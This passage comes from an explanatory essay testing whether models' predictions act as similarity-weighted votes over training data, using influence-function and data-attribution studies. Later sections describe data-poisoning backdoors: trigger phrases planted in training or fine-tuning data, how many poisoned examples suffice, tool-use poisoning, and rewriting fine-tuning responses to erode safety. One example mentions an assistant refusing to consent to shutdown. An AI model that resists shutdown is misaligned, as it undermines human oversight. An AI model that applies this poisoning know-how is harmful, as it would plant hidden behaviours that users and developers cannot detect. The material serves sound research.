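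A store of programs can produce answers that a store of labels can't. If the programs "add 2" and "add 4" get equal weight, blending them gives 13 for the input 10, even if 13 was never the answer to any training example. A vote over labels would then give 13 a probability of zero. But the program account makes fewer firm predictions, because nobody has listed the stored programs or said how far a model can interpolate between them. Chollet did offer one concrete example, that language models trained on millions of additions get only about 70% of new ones right, but the small transformers that Du and colleagues trained on 40,000 four-digit additions got nearly all new ones right. Critics also doubt that applying a known method differs in kind from inventing one, and suggest that a larger model may simply invent more methods.

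Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis". He argues that these systems generate text from formulas, that formulas are how people hand down traditions, and that generative AI is therefore a mechanised form of tradition. He does not mean this as an insult, since he thinks much of human culture is formulaic too. His references include Albert Lord's study of oral epic poets, who composed long new songs out of stock phrases and scenes. To support the retrieval part, he cites research on which training documents influence a model's answers. The claim depends heavily on what "synthesis" means. If it covers any new combination of old parts, the account is probably true of both language models and most mathematicians.

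Recent mathematics is a hard test for both views, because the training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave AI models ten research questions that mathematicians chose as unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people used the counterexample's main technique to disprove another major conjecture a week later, so it was new enough to be useful to experts. In September, 10,000 AI agents found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which settled one of the Millennium Prize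 problems. Kakaes notes in *Transformation* that the result built on a long research programme.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), published in August, a month before the Navier–Stokes result, called AI models' mathematical results stunning but judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". A narrower doubt has held up better. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics.

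These proofs show that the models were not retrieving finished answers. They fit Chollet's exception for search better than his claim about models on their own, since at least the Navier–Stokes result came from thousands of agents working together. Shalizi's account can still be right if a long proof can be a synthesis of known techniques, as the Navier–Stokes result partly was. The weighted-vote hypothesis remains possible only as a claim about single tokens, thousands of which make up a proof.

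### Can votes for single tokens add up to a proof?

A language model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the prompt and predicting again. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that training fits the model's probabilities to text that people wrote, but generation applies them repeatedly to the model's own output. The whole output need not resemble any training document, even if every step does.

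Token-by-token votes can combine into a general procedure, as school addition illustrates. To add two long numbers on paper, one looks at two digits and a carry, writes down a digit, and notes the new carry. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, so a lookup table with 200 entries is enough to add numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has ever added, provided each step is written down. For votes to work this way, the measure of similarity has to pick out the right two digits and the carry and ignore everything else in the prompt, so much of the difficulty lies in the kernel, as with modular addition.

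Errors are another obstacle. If each token has a 99% chance of being acceptable and one bad token ruins the argument, a proof of 1,000 tokens succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A program that checks proofs could find a correct one among many attempts, and 100,000 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. This calculation leaves out real models' ability to notice and repair mistakes.

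Stored passages may become less useful as the output grows longer. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* found that adding a vote from stored passages did not clearly improve generated text, and that the vote's probabilities spread out faster than the model's own as generation continued. A likely reason is that the search then uses text the model wrote, which may not have close neighbours in the training data. This finding is specific to kNN-LM, and other methods that generate text through repeated votes may not have the same problem.

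### Rewards are not labels

Language models that solve hard mathematical problems usually go through reinforcement learning after training on text. The model writes its own attempts, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns from this reward, often a single number for thousands of tokens, rather than from a correct next token to copy.

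We can still write the result as a sum over examples, because each update is a reward multiplied by a gradient. The examples in these updates are the model's own attempts, so the full sum now includes them as well as the training text. An attempt that scores below average lowers the probabilities of its tokens.

A standard form of reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities $p_0$. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible solution is

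$$p(y|x)=\frac{p_0(y|x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y'|x)\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose $p_0$ is exactly a weighted vote over human text and gives the correct method for a problem a probability of only 1%, because most people tried something else. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises that probability to 99.6%. It does so by multiplying each training example's vote by a factor that depends on the example's label, which breaks the rule that similarity may depend only on the inputs.

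Under the same formula, no reward can raise a method's probability if the original vote sets it to exactly zero. A trained network almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but it can give a long and unusual argument a probability so small that the model would never write it in practice. Reinforcement learning can then reach such an argument only through intermediate successes, each of which makes the next one more likely. After many rounds, the model may regularly write arguments that would have had almost no chance under a vote over the original text.

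## How well can the effect of removing or adding examples be predicted?

If the causal reading of the weighted-vote hypothesis is correct, a short calculation should predict the effect of any change to the training data. This reading has the most practical value, because anyone who wants to correct a model needs to know which examples to delete, add or relabel. Researchers in training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to an output, have tested these predictions by retraining models on altered data.

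### What a vote predicts

Let $p$ be the probability of a label and $w_j$ the share of the vote that belongs to example $j$. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the example has that label and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting the example takes $w_jy_j$ out of the votes for the label and $w_j$ out of the total, so the new probability is $(p-w_jy_j)/(1-w_j)$. The change is

$$\Delta p=\frac{w_j}{1-w_j}\,(p-y_j)$$

Relabelling doesn't change the total, so giving the example this label raises $p$ by exactly $w_j$, and taking it away lowers $p$ by the same amount. A new example that gets a share $v$ of the enlarged vote changes $p$ by $v(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 or 0 as before. The table applies these formulas to the earlier picture, whose neighbours were two cats, with 45% and 30% of the vote, and a dog, with 25%.

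| Change to the training set | Probability of cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | |
| Delete the nearer cat | 0.545 | −0.205 |
| Delete the other cat | 0.643 | −0.107 |
| Delete both cats | 0 | −0.750 |
| Relabel the nearer cat as a dog | 0.300 | −0.450 |
| Relabel both cats as dogs | 0 | −0.750 |
| Add a second dog with similarity 0.5 | 0.600 | −0.150 |

Deleting each cat separately lowers cat's share of the vote by a total of 0.31, but deleting both lowers it by 0.75, because either cat alone still outweighs the dog. The effects of relabelling do add up. Relabelling each cat separately lowers the share by 0.45 and 0.30, and relabelling both lowers it by 0.75.

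The gap is much larger when many examples support the same answer. Suppose 50 equally similar passages support an answer, and the passages against it have a combined weight equal to one of those 50. The answer's probability is 50/51, or 0.98. Deleting one supporting passage lowers it by 0.0004, and 50 such effects add up to 0.02, but deleting all 50 passages lowers it by 0.98. Since the effects of deleting redundant examples don't add up even in a pure vote, their failure to add up is not evidence against voting.

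Removing a group of examples with total share $W$ of the vote changes the label's share, $p$, by $W/(1-W)$ times the difference between $p$ and the group's own weighted share of the label. When $W$ is small, the denominator is almost 1, so the change is close to the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. This should hold for small deletions when the vote is spread over many examples.

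### Estimating a deletion without retraining

An influence function gives the rate at which an output changes as one training example counts slightly more or less. Multiplying that rate by −1 estimates the effect of deleting the example. For a vote, the rate is $w_j(y_j-p)$, so the estimate omits the division by $1-w_j$ in the exact effect. The estimated fall from deleting the nearer cat is 0.11, while the true fall is 0.20. For an example with 1% of the vote, the estimate is only 1% too small.

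For a model that minimises a total loss $L$, the rate follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at the minimum.

1. Giving example $j$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to where $\nabla L+\epsilon\nabla\ell_j=0$, with $\ell_j$ the loss on that example.
2. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_j=0$. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the total loss, and it measures how strongly the training data resist a change in the parameters.
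3. Solving for the change in the parameters and applying the chain rule to an output $f(x)$ gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$$

This estimate can be far off. The earlier model $f(x)=wx$, trained on $x=1$ with label 1 and $x=2$ with label 0, ends at $w=0.2$ and gives 0.6 at $x=3$. With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is $1^2+2^2=5$ and the second example's gradient is 0.8. The predicted increase from deleting that example is therefore $3\times0.8/5=0.48$, which would bring the output to 1.08, but retraining gives 3. The second example accounts for four fifths of $H$, and dividing 0.48 by $1-4/5$ gives the correct increase of 2.4. This is the same correction as in the vote, with the example's share of $H$ in place of its share of the votes, although this model is not a vote.

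In networks with billions of parameters, the Hessian is too large to invert, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximate it with a method called EK-FAC. They also acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. The estimates describe a more local change around the trained parameters, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss events such as a global rearrangement of the model's internal representation (grokking is one example).

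Other methods follow the effect of an example through the training steps instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such methods in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* To test an example, they skipped it in one training step, finished training and recorded the change in loss on other data. The table shows the rank correlation between the true and estimated changes. All the models were trained with AdamW, but earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent.

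| Model | Learning rate | Estimate that follows AdamW | Estimate that assumes plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

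Most of the remaining error comes from treating each change as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining, much as it did when Jeffares and colleagues rewrote networks as sums over labels.

### Learning the effects from thousands of retrainings

With enough computing power, one can estimate the effects directly from trained models, without a theory. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, which would take about a week on eight GPUs. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a classifier's margin from a list of which training images were used to train it. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The formula contains one number for each training image and no information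 about what the images show.

On new random halves of the training set, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of models trained on those halves. The formulas also worked when the deleted images were chosen to cause errors. For half the test images, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the models misclassify the image. Mislabelling 35 training images was enough when the researchers chose both the images and the new labels.

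To produce these two numbers, a vote would have to be spread over a fairly large number of images with unequal weights. If a rule copied the label of the single nearest image, and the researchers could identify that image, relabelling it alone would flip the answer. If all the voting images counted equally, flipping the answer by relabelling them as the runner-up would take half as many images as deleting them, since each relabelled image moves a vote from one side to the other. The observed ratio is nearer one to six, which is consistent with weights that fall with rank. For example, if the $i$-th heaviest voter counts in proportion to $1/i^{2/3}$, the top 35 have about half as much weight as the top 200. The two measured numbers are typical values from a search guided by estimates, so they give only a rough idea of how the weights are distributed.

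The signs of the fitted coefficients also partly agree with a vote. In a broad vote, a formula fitted to the probabilities on random halves of the training set would give example $j$ a coefficient of about $2w_j(y_j-p)$, which is positive for every example with the label and negative for every other example. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive coefficients tend to belong to similar images of the same class, and the largest negative ones to similar images of other classes. But a vote with a fixed kernel allows no exceptions to the sign rule, and kernel regression would often show the same tendency among its largest coefficients. Kernel regression can break the rule, as in the earlier example where deleting a cat *raised* the score for "cat", so counting such cases among the smaller coefficients would be a better test.

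### Predicting one particular model

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) obtained nearly perfect forecasts for individual models by computing the influence function exactly, without approximating the Hessian. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Their method works backwards through these steps from the finished model's output, recording at each one how much a small change in each example's weight would have altered that output. An example's influence is the sum of these effects over all the steps.

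Ilyas and Engstrom used the linear datamodeling score to test how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing training examples. To compute it, one drops a random set of training examples, retrains the model, and records the loss on a test example. One also predicts that loss by adding up the attribution scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the real and predicted losses over many such sets, which Ilyas and Engstrom averaged over the test examples.

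With a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the prediction score for a ResNet-9 image classifier was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. In a second test, Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, was fine-tuned on instructions and tested on exam questions. The score was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than random guessing. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the score was also near 1 for small deletions.

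These scores depend on fixing all the randomness in training, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. Retraining on the same data normally gives a somewhat different model, and no attribution method can predict that difference from the data. If changes in the data move a test loss by a typical amount $s$, and random variation moves it by $r$, the best possible correlation is about $s/\sqrt{s^2+r^2}$. When $r$ is three times as large as $s$, even a perfect method would score only 0.32. Dropping 1% of the data usually has a small effect, so the noise can easily hide it. Fixing the randomness makes $r$ zero, and the task is then to predict what this particular model would have done with other data. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, which aim to predict the average over many retrainings.

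Ilyas and Engstrom's method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a tiny change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, and they say that finding a smooth version of a standard procedure can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and analyse only the steps after that. For every test example, the calculation also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

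This success does not by itself support the weighted-vote hypothesis. A score near 1 means the output is close to linear in the example weights near the full training set, and any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough range. The model $f(x)=wx$, fitted to a thousand ordinary examples, would pass this test easily, although it is not a vote. MAGIC never measures how similar two inputs are. A test of voting would put similarities fixed in advance into the deletion formula and compare the result with retraining.

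Ilyas and Engstrom report that the score falls as they drop more data, up to 20%. If a vote is spread over many examples, any random fifth of them has about a fifth of the weight. The true change is then the linear estimate divided by about 0.8, whichever fifth is removed. The estimates and the true changes therefore rank the removals in nearly the same order, and the score should stay near 1. The decline could come from a vote concentrated on a few examples, from similarities that change with the data, or from ordinary curvature in a model that doesn't vote.

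### Which documents influence a language model?

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence roughly followed a power law across training sequences. A few sequences had far more influence than the rest, but the total was spread over many. The researchers take this as evidence that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few passages.

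As models grew, the most influential text also became more abstractly related to the exchange being studied. In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that its experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little else to do with it. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they have to leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert. If we treat each passage's influence as a similarity-weighted vote, the larger model's kernel compares situations more than wording.

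Grosse and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that influence falls almost to zero when the key phrases of a training sequence appear in the opposite order. A vote over next tokens would behave the same way. "The capital of France is Paris" votes for "Paris" after a mention of France, while "Paris is the capital of France" votes for "France" after a mention of Paris and so contributes nothing to the first prediction. This agreement is only weak evidence for voting, because models that don't vote also learn to predict in one direction. The study also covered only some of the models' parameters and searched only a fraction of the training text.

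Language models seem to use training data differently for factual and mathematical questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) examined how 2.5 billion tokens of training text influenced models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each factual question had a mostly distinct set of influential documents. For simple mathematical tasks, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated the method with formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "unlike retrieval".

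This is good evidence against a vote in which documents supply finished answers, because a worked example with different numbers usually doesn't contain the answer. It is weaker evidence against a vote for single tokens, because most tokens in a written solution set out the steps, and a document with the same steps could vote for those. The kernel would then have to ignore the numbers while the model is choosing the method and use them when the arithmetic starts.

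### Testing the rankings by removing the evidence

The studies by Grosse, Ruis and their colleagues ranked documents but did not retrain the models without them. In smaller tests, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence estimates did poorly in most settings. They blame approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the more basic problem that a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour.

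Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed every sentence they could find with a certain property and trained again. If the second model failed on a question that the first had answered correctly, the removed sentences were responsible. The researchers could then check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

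Four of the properties were grammatical. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). The full model preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time, and removing the relevant sentences lowered this to 54%, close to guessing. The table shows how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the best influence method had the property, as a share, and how BM25 compared. BM25 is a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

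| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few…" but not "there are all…" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

For these rankings, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer. The ranking was much less useful without this subtraction for the words that need a negative and for "himself".

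Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Under the hypothesis, these sentences would be voters with a partial resemblance. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any sentence resembles another in some respect.

Facts were surprisingly hard to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, along with many that mentioned only one. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training text. Deleting the most direct evidence for these facts removed 261 of them, so about 60% remained. The filter probably missed some sentences that used other names. The models also seem to rely on sentences that mention only one part of a fact, which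 made up 66% of the top-ranked sentences, compared with 19% that mentioned both.

Deletion sometimes corrected the full model's mistakes. For example, deleting "Warsaw" could make "Prague" the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Voting produces this effect automatically, because removing votes for one answer raises the share of every other answer. But any model whose probabilities add up to one can behave the same way.

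### Repeated facts and groups of examples

When many training documents teach the same fact, it is harder to identify the ones responsible for a model's answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a language model, on invented facts. In one task, the documents described new functions that each always return a fixed value, which the model could have learned only from those documents. With one document per function, a gradient-based method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. The accuracy of EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the wording of the question but described another function reduced TRAK's accuracy to nearly zero.

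In a vote, repetition would make each document matter less, as in the example with 50 passages, but each of the 50 would still count for more than an unrelated document. A vote therefore wouldn't explain the decline in the rankings, unless the estimates are too noisy to detect such small effects. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to averaging scores over the whole document, which obscures the few tokens that carry the relevant fact. For one simple gradient method, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens and changing the loss used to compute gradients raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%.

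The examples with the best individual scores often don't form the best group. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that adding up individual scores counts near-duplicates repeatedly. They score a group by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without it, using a statistical model whose kernel is the trained network's tangent kernel. For large datasets, they use a version that needs less computation, building the group one example at a time by adding whichever example most reduces the remaining uncertainty.

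Suppose the initial uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1 and each label has noise with variance 0.1. Example A has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, B has a similarity of 0.5 and is unrelated to A, and A also has an exact duplicate. Learning from A lowers the variance by 0.58, to 0.42. Adding the duplicate would then lower it by 0.03, while adding B would lower it by 0.23. Scoring each example separately would favor A and its duplicate, but A and B together lower the variance more. This calculation doesn't use the label values, so it shows which examples inform a prediction but not the direction in which they move it.

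Deleting whole documents can also be an imprecise way to remove a behaviour. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Penalising the responsible tokens, about 2% of the total, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. If these models' predictions are votes over training data, each document contributes many votes, and its total score can hide opposing ones.

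### Deleting compared with rewriting

Changing a training example's answer can affect a prediction much more than deleting the example. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 and one training example with that answer has 1% of the vote. Deleting the example lowers the probability by 0.001, whereas changing its answer lowers the probability by 0.01.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting or reweighting training examples with rewriting their responses, using four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used influence functions to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the strongest estimated effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses as refusals made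 the models decline more often, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models decline less often.

The difference in size is expected if predictions are similarity-weighted votes. The changes in the wrong direction are harder to explain, though they may be due only to influence estimates with the wrong sign or to random variation larger than the effects.

A follow-up experiment on harmful requests is hard to explain as a vote with a fixed kernel. On one benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 when influential examples were rewritten to encourage compliance, but it also fell to 0.35 when randomly chosen examples were rewritten the same way. A random 2.5% of the examples has 2.5% of the vote on average, so relabelling them should change a probability by about 2.5 points at most. Picking the most probable token can magnify a small change, but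 a 44-point drop would require nearly half the requests to have been almost tied beforehand. More probably, the rewritten examples changed which inputs the model treats as similar, or taught it something more general than their own answers, as other cases of broad behaviour change also suggest.

Deletion and added weight can be compared in another way. In a vote with a fixed kernel, extra weight $\alpha$ on example $j$ changes the probability by

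$$\frac{\alpha w_j(y_j-p)}{1+\alpha w_j}$$

Among examples with the same label, both this change and the effect of deletion get larger as $w_j$ grows, so the two methods must rank all the examples in exactly opposite orders, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, computed both effects exactly for a simple clothing-image classifier that is not a vote. Its two rankings disagreed more and more as they changed the size of the extra weight. This test is more useful here than a high linear datamodeling score, because a vote has to pass it and an ordinary model can fail it.

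### Does resemblance alone pick the voters?

If similarity determines how much each training example influences a prediction, a simple similarity measure should find the influential examples about as well as gradients do. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *DATE-LM*, a set of attribution tests. One task was to find the training documents that support a fact, and another was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version of the second task, the harmless examples included safe replies to toxic requests. The table shows the share of supporting documents in the top 50 for the fact task, and a measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, for the unsafe-example task.

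| Score | Facts, Pythia-1B | Facts, Llama3.1-8B | Unsafe examples, Llama3.1-8B | With safe replies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 0.31 | 0.31 | not tested | not tested |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradients, divided by length | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradients, not divided | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

No method was best in every case. On the larger model, similarity between internal vectors did as well as the best gradient score shown here for facts, and much better for unsafe examples. Gradient scores did better for facts on the smaller model.

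Word matching scored low partly because Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents, such as "Microsoft" with "Google", to make matching words less useful. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, each invented function had a unique name, and BM25 beat most gradient methods, while the similarity of final-layer vectors did badly. These results are better evidence of whether a benchmark contains distinctive words than of whether models vote.

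A method can find related documents without accurately predicting how a model would change if they were removed. The methods differed little when used to choose training data that would improve a model. On a broad exam, Llama3 8B averaged 60.2% accuracy with randomly selected data, 61.2% with data selected by similarity of internal vectors, and 58.4% with data selected by a gradient score. Matlin and colleagues cite pretraining studies in which choosing text by its similarity to a target collection did no better than choosing at random.

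Similarity alone is not enough to predict an example's influence. Safe replies to toxic requests, for instance, closely resemble the unsafe examples but have the opposite label. A similarity score ranks them alongside the unsafe examples, though they would be among the strongest votes against an unsafe answer. An example's influence is $w_j(y_j-p)$, so predicting it requires the label $y_j$ and the current prediction $p$ as well as the similarity $w_j$.

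Li and colleagues show that gradient-based scores are related to similarity scores. To a first approximation, the effect of training on an example for one step is a kernel multiplied by two other factors: how the measured behaviour depends on the query's output, and how strongly the example's loss depends on the example's own output. A similarity score uses only the kernel. Adding the other two factors closed much of the gap between the two kinds of method.

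With cross-entropy, the second factor is proportional to the example's own error, as in the earlier sums over residuals, so an example that the finished model predicts with near certainty has almost no influence. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by computing gradients of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which do not shrink as the model becomes confident. They then deleted the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark of facts, retrained, and measured how much accuracy fell. With log-odds gradients, the fall at the largest deletion grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, where the score was also limited to the top ten tokens.

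So the rankings predicted the results of retraining better when well-learned examples kept their influence, as they would in a vote. An explanation that doesn't involve voting is that an example the finished model predicts perfectly may have had a large error early in training and had most of its effect then. Its final error is a poor measure of that effect. Domingos's sum over residuals also counts this early contribution.

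## Does the number or the share of contrary examples decide the answer?

Suppose a few hundred training documents give one answer to a question, while the rest of a huge training set supports another. The model might give the contrary answer because enough documents support it, or reject it because those documents are such a small share of the data. Treating predictions as similarity-weighted votes implies a definite outcome, which several experiments on planted, deleted and conflicting documents can test.

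### What a vote forecasts

Let $m$ contrary examples have a similarity of 1 to the new input, and let $N$ ordinary examples, all with the usual answer, have an average similarity of $e$. The contrary answer then gets a probability of

$$p=\frac{m}{m+Ne}$$

The table gives this probability for 250 contrary examples.

| Average similarity $e$ | 1 million ordinary examples | 2 million | 20 million |
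|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.926 |
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.012 |

In the first row, a million ordinary examples together have as much weight as one contrary example, so doubling the number of ordinary examples barely changes the probability. In the second row, they have as much weight as 1,000 contrary examples, and doubling their number nearly halves the probability. A fixed number of contrary examples can therefore be enough to decide the answer on inputs unlike the rest of the data, such as a prompt containing a nonsense phrase, but on common kinds of input the answer depends on the share of examples that are contrary.

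The count never matters by itself, though. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $N$ gives $p=r/(r+e)$, where $r=m/N$, so having ten times as many of both kinds of example leaves $p$ unchanged. The count seems to decide the answer on unusual inputs only because $r$ is already far above $e$. Reaching a probability of one half takes $m=Ne$ contrary examples, and that number doubles when the dataset doubles in size. A good test has to find the smallest number of contrary examples that changes the answer and check whether that number grows with the dataset.

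### Planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data in which gibberish follows a rare phrase. With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

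The voting account predicts that 250 documents can succeed at every size when the input is unusual, but it is hard to reconcile with the failure of 100. Suppose the attack fails when the planted answer gets less than half the vote. If 100 documents fail on the smallest dataset, then $Ne$ is above 100 there. The largest dataset is 43 times bigger, so with the same kernel $Ne$ would be above 4,300, and 250 documents would get less than 6% of the vote. To explain both results, the average similarity between ordinary text and the rare phrase would have to be at least 17 times lower in the largest model than in the smallest. This is possible because larger models may distinguish unusual phrases more sharply, but then the similarity depends on the model and its training data.

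The fine-tuning results are a more direct test. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages after a specific phrase, 50 to 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A vote with a fixed kernel would need about a hundred times as many planted examples in the larger dataset. According to the equation they fitted to their results, the larger dataset needs only about five more. They warn that other equations could fit equally well, but no plausible one would give an increase of several thousand.

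Souly and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results, neither of which involves a vote. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution, and a model may need a certain number of successive training steps on planted data. In support of the second idea, models needed more planted examples when many of them were packed into the same batch, the group of examples processed in one training step. Lower learning rates also raised the number needed, though the formula for a vote includes neither learning rates nor batches.

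*SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to models that operate software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the attack's success depended on the number of planted examples and had no consistent relation to their share of the data. The attack failed in every run with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up nearly half the data.

### Ordinary examples can strengthen contrary ones

In a vote with a fixed kernel, adding examples with other labels cannot raise the probability of the contrary label. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found several cases where adding such examples does raise it. In the simplest, they fine-tuned a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as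 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

None of the added images votes for 7, so they could only have lowered its share. More training doesn't explain the rise either, because every run had the same number of steps. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%.

This is probably because the added images show which feature goes with the wrong label. In the original data, the digits labelled 7 all have both the patch and the shape of a digit from 0 to 4, so a network can learn to predict 7 from either. The added images pair those shapes with their correct labels, so only the patch still predicts 7.

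Clarke and colleagues describe this with a small regression model. Let $\alpha$ be the effect of the ordinary feature (here, the shape) and $\beta$ the effect of the unusual one (the patch). With $n_p$ planted examples and $n_c$ closely matching clean ones, training minimises

$$n_p(\alpha+\beta-1)^2+(n_c+a)\alpha^2+c\beta^2$$

The first term pushes the two effects to add up to 1 on planted examples, and $n_c\alpha^2$ pushes the ordinary feature's effect to 0 on clean ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalise large effects, with $c$ much greater than $a$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $(n_c+a)\alpha=c\beta=n_p(1-\alpha-\beta)$, and solving for $\beta$ gives

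$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}$$

With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and 5,000 planted examples, $\beta$ is 0.03 without clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000 of them. This is kernel regression with a fixed kernel, so the effect doesn't require the network to change its measure of similarity, but it does require solving for coefficients instead of counting votes. The model doesn't explain how one language model learned a planted behaviour from about 50,000 planted examples alone, since $\beta$ can never exceed 0.032 without clean examples.

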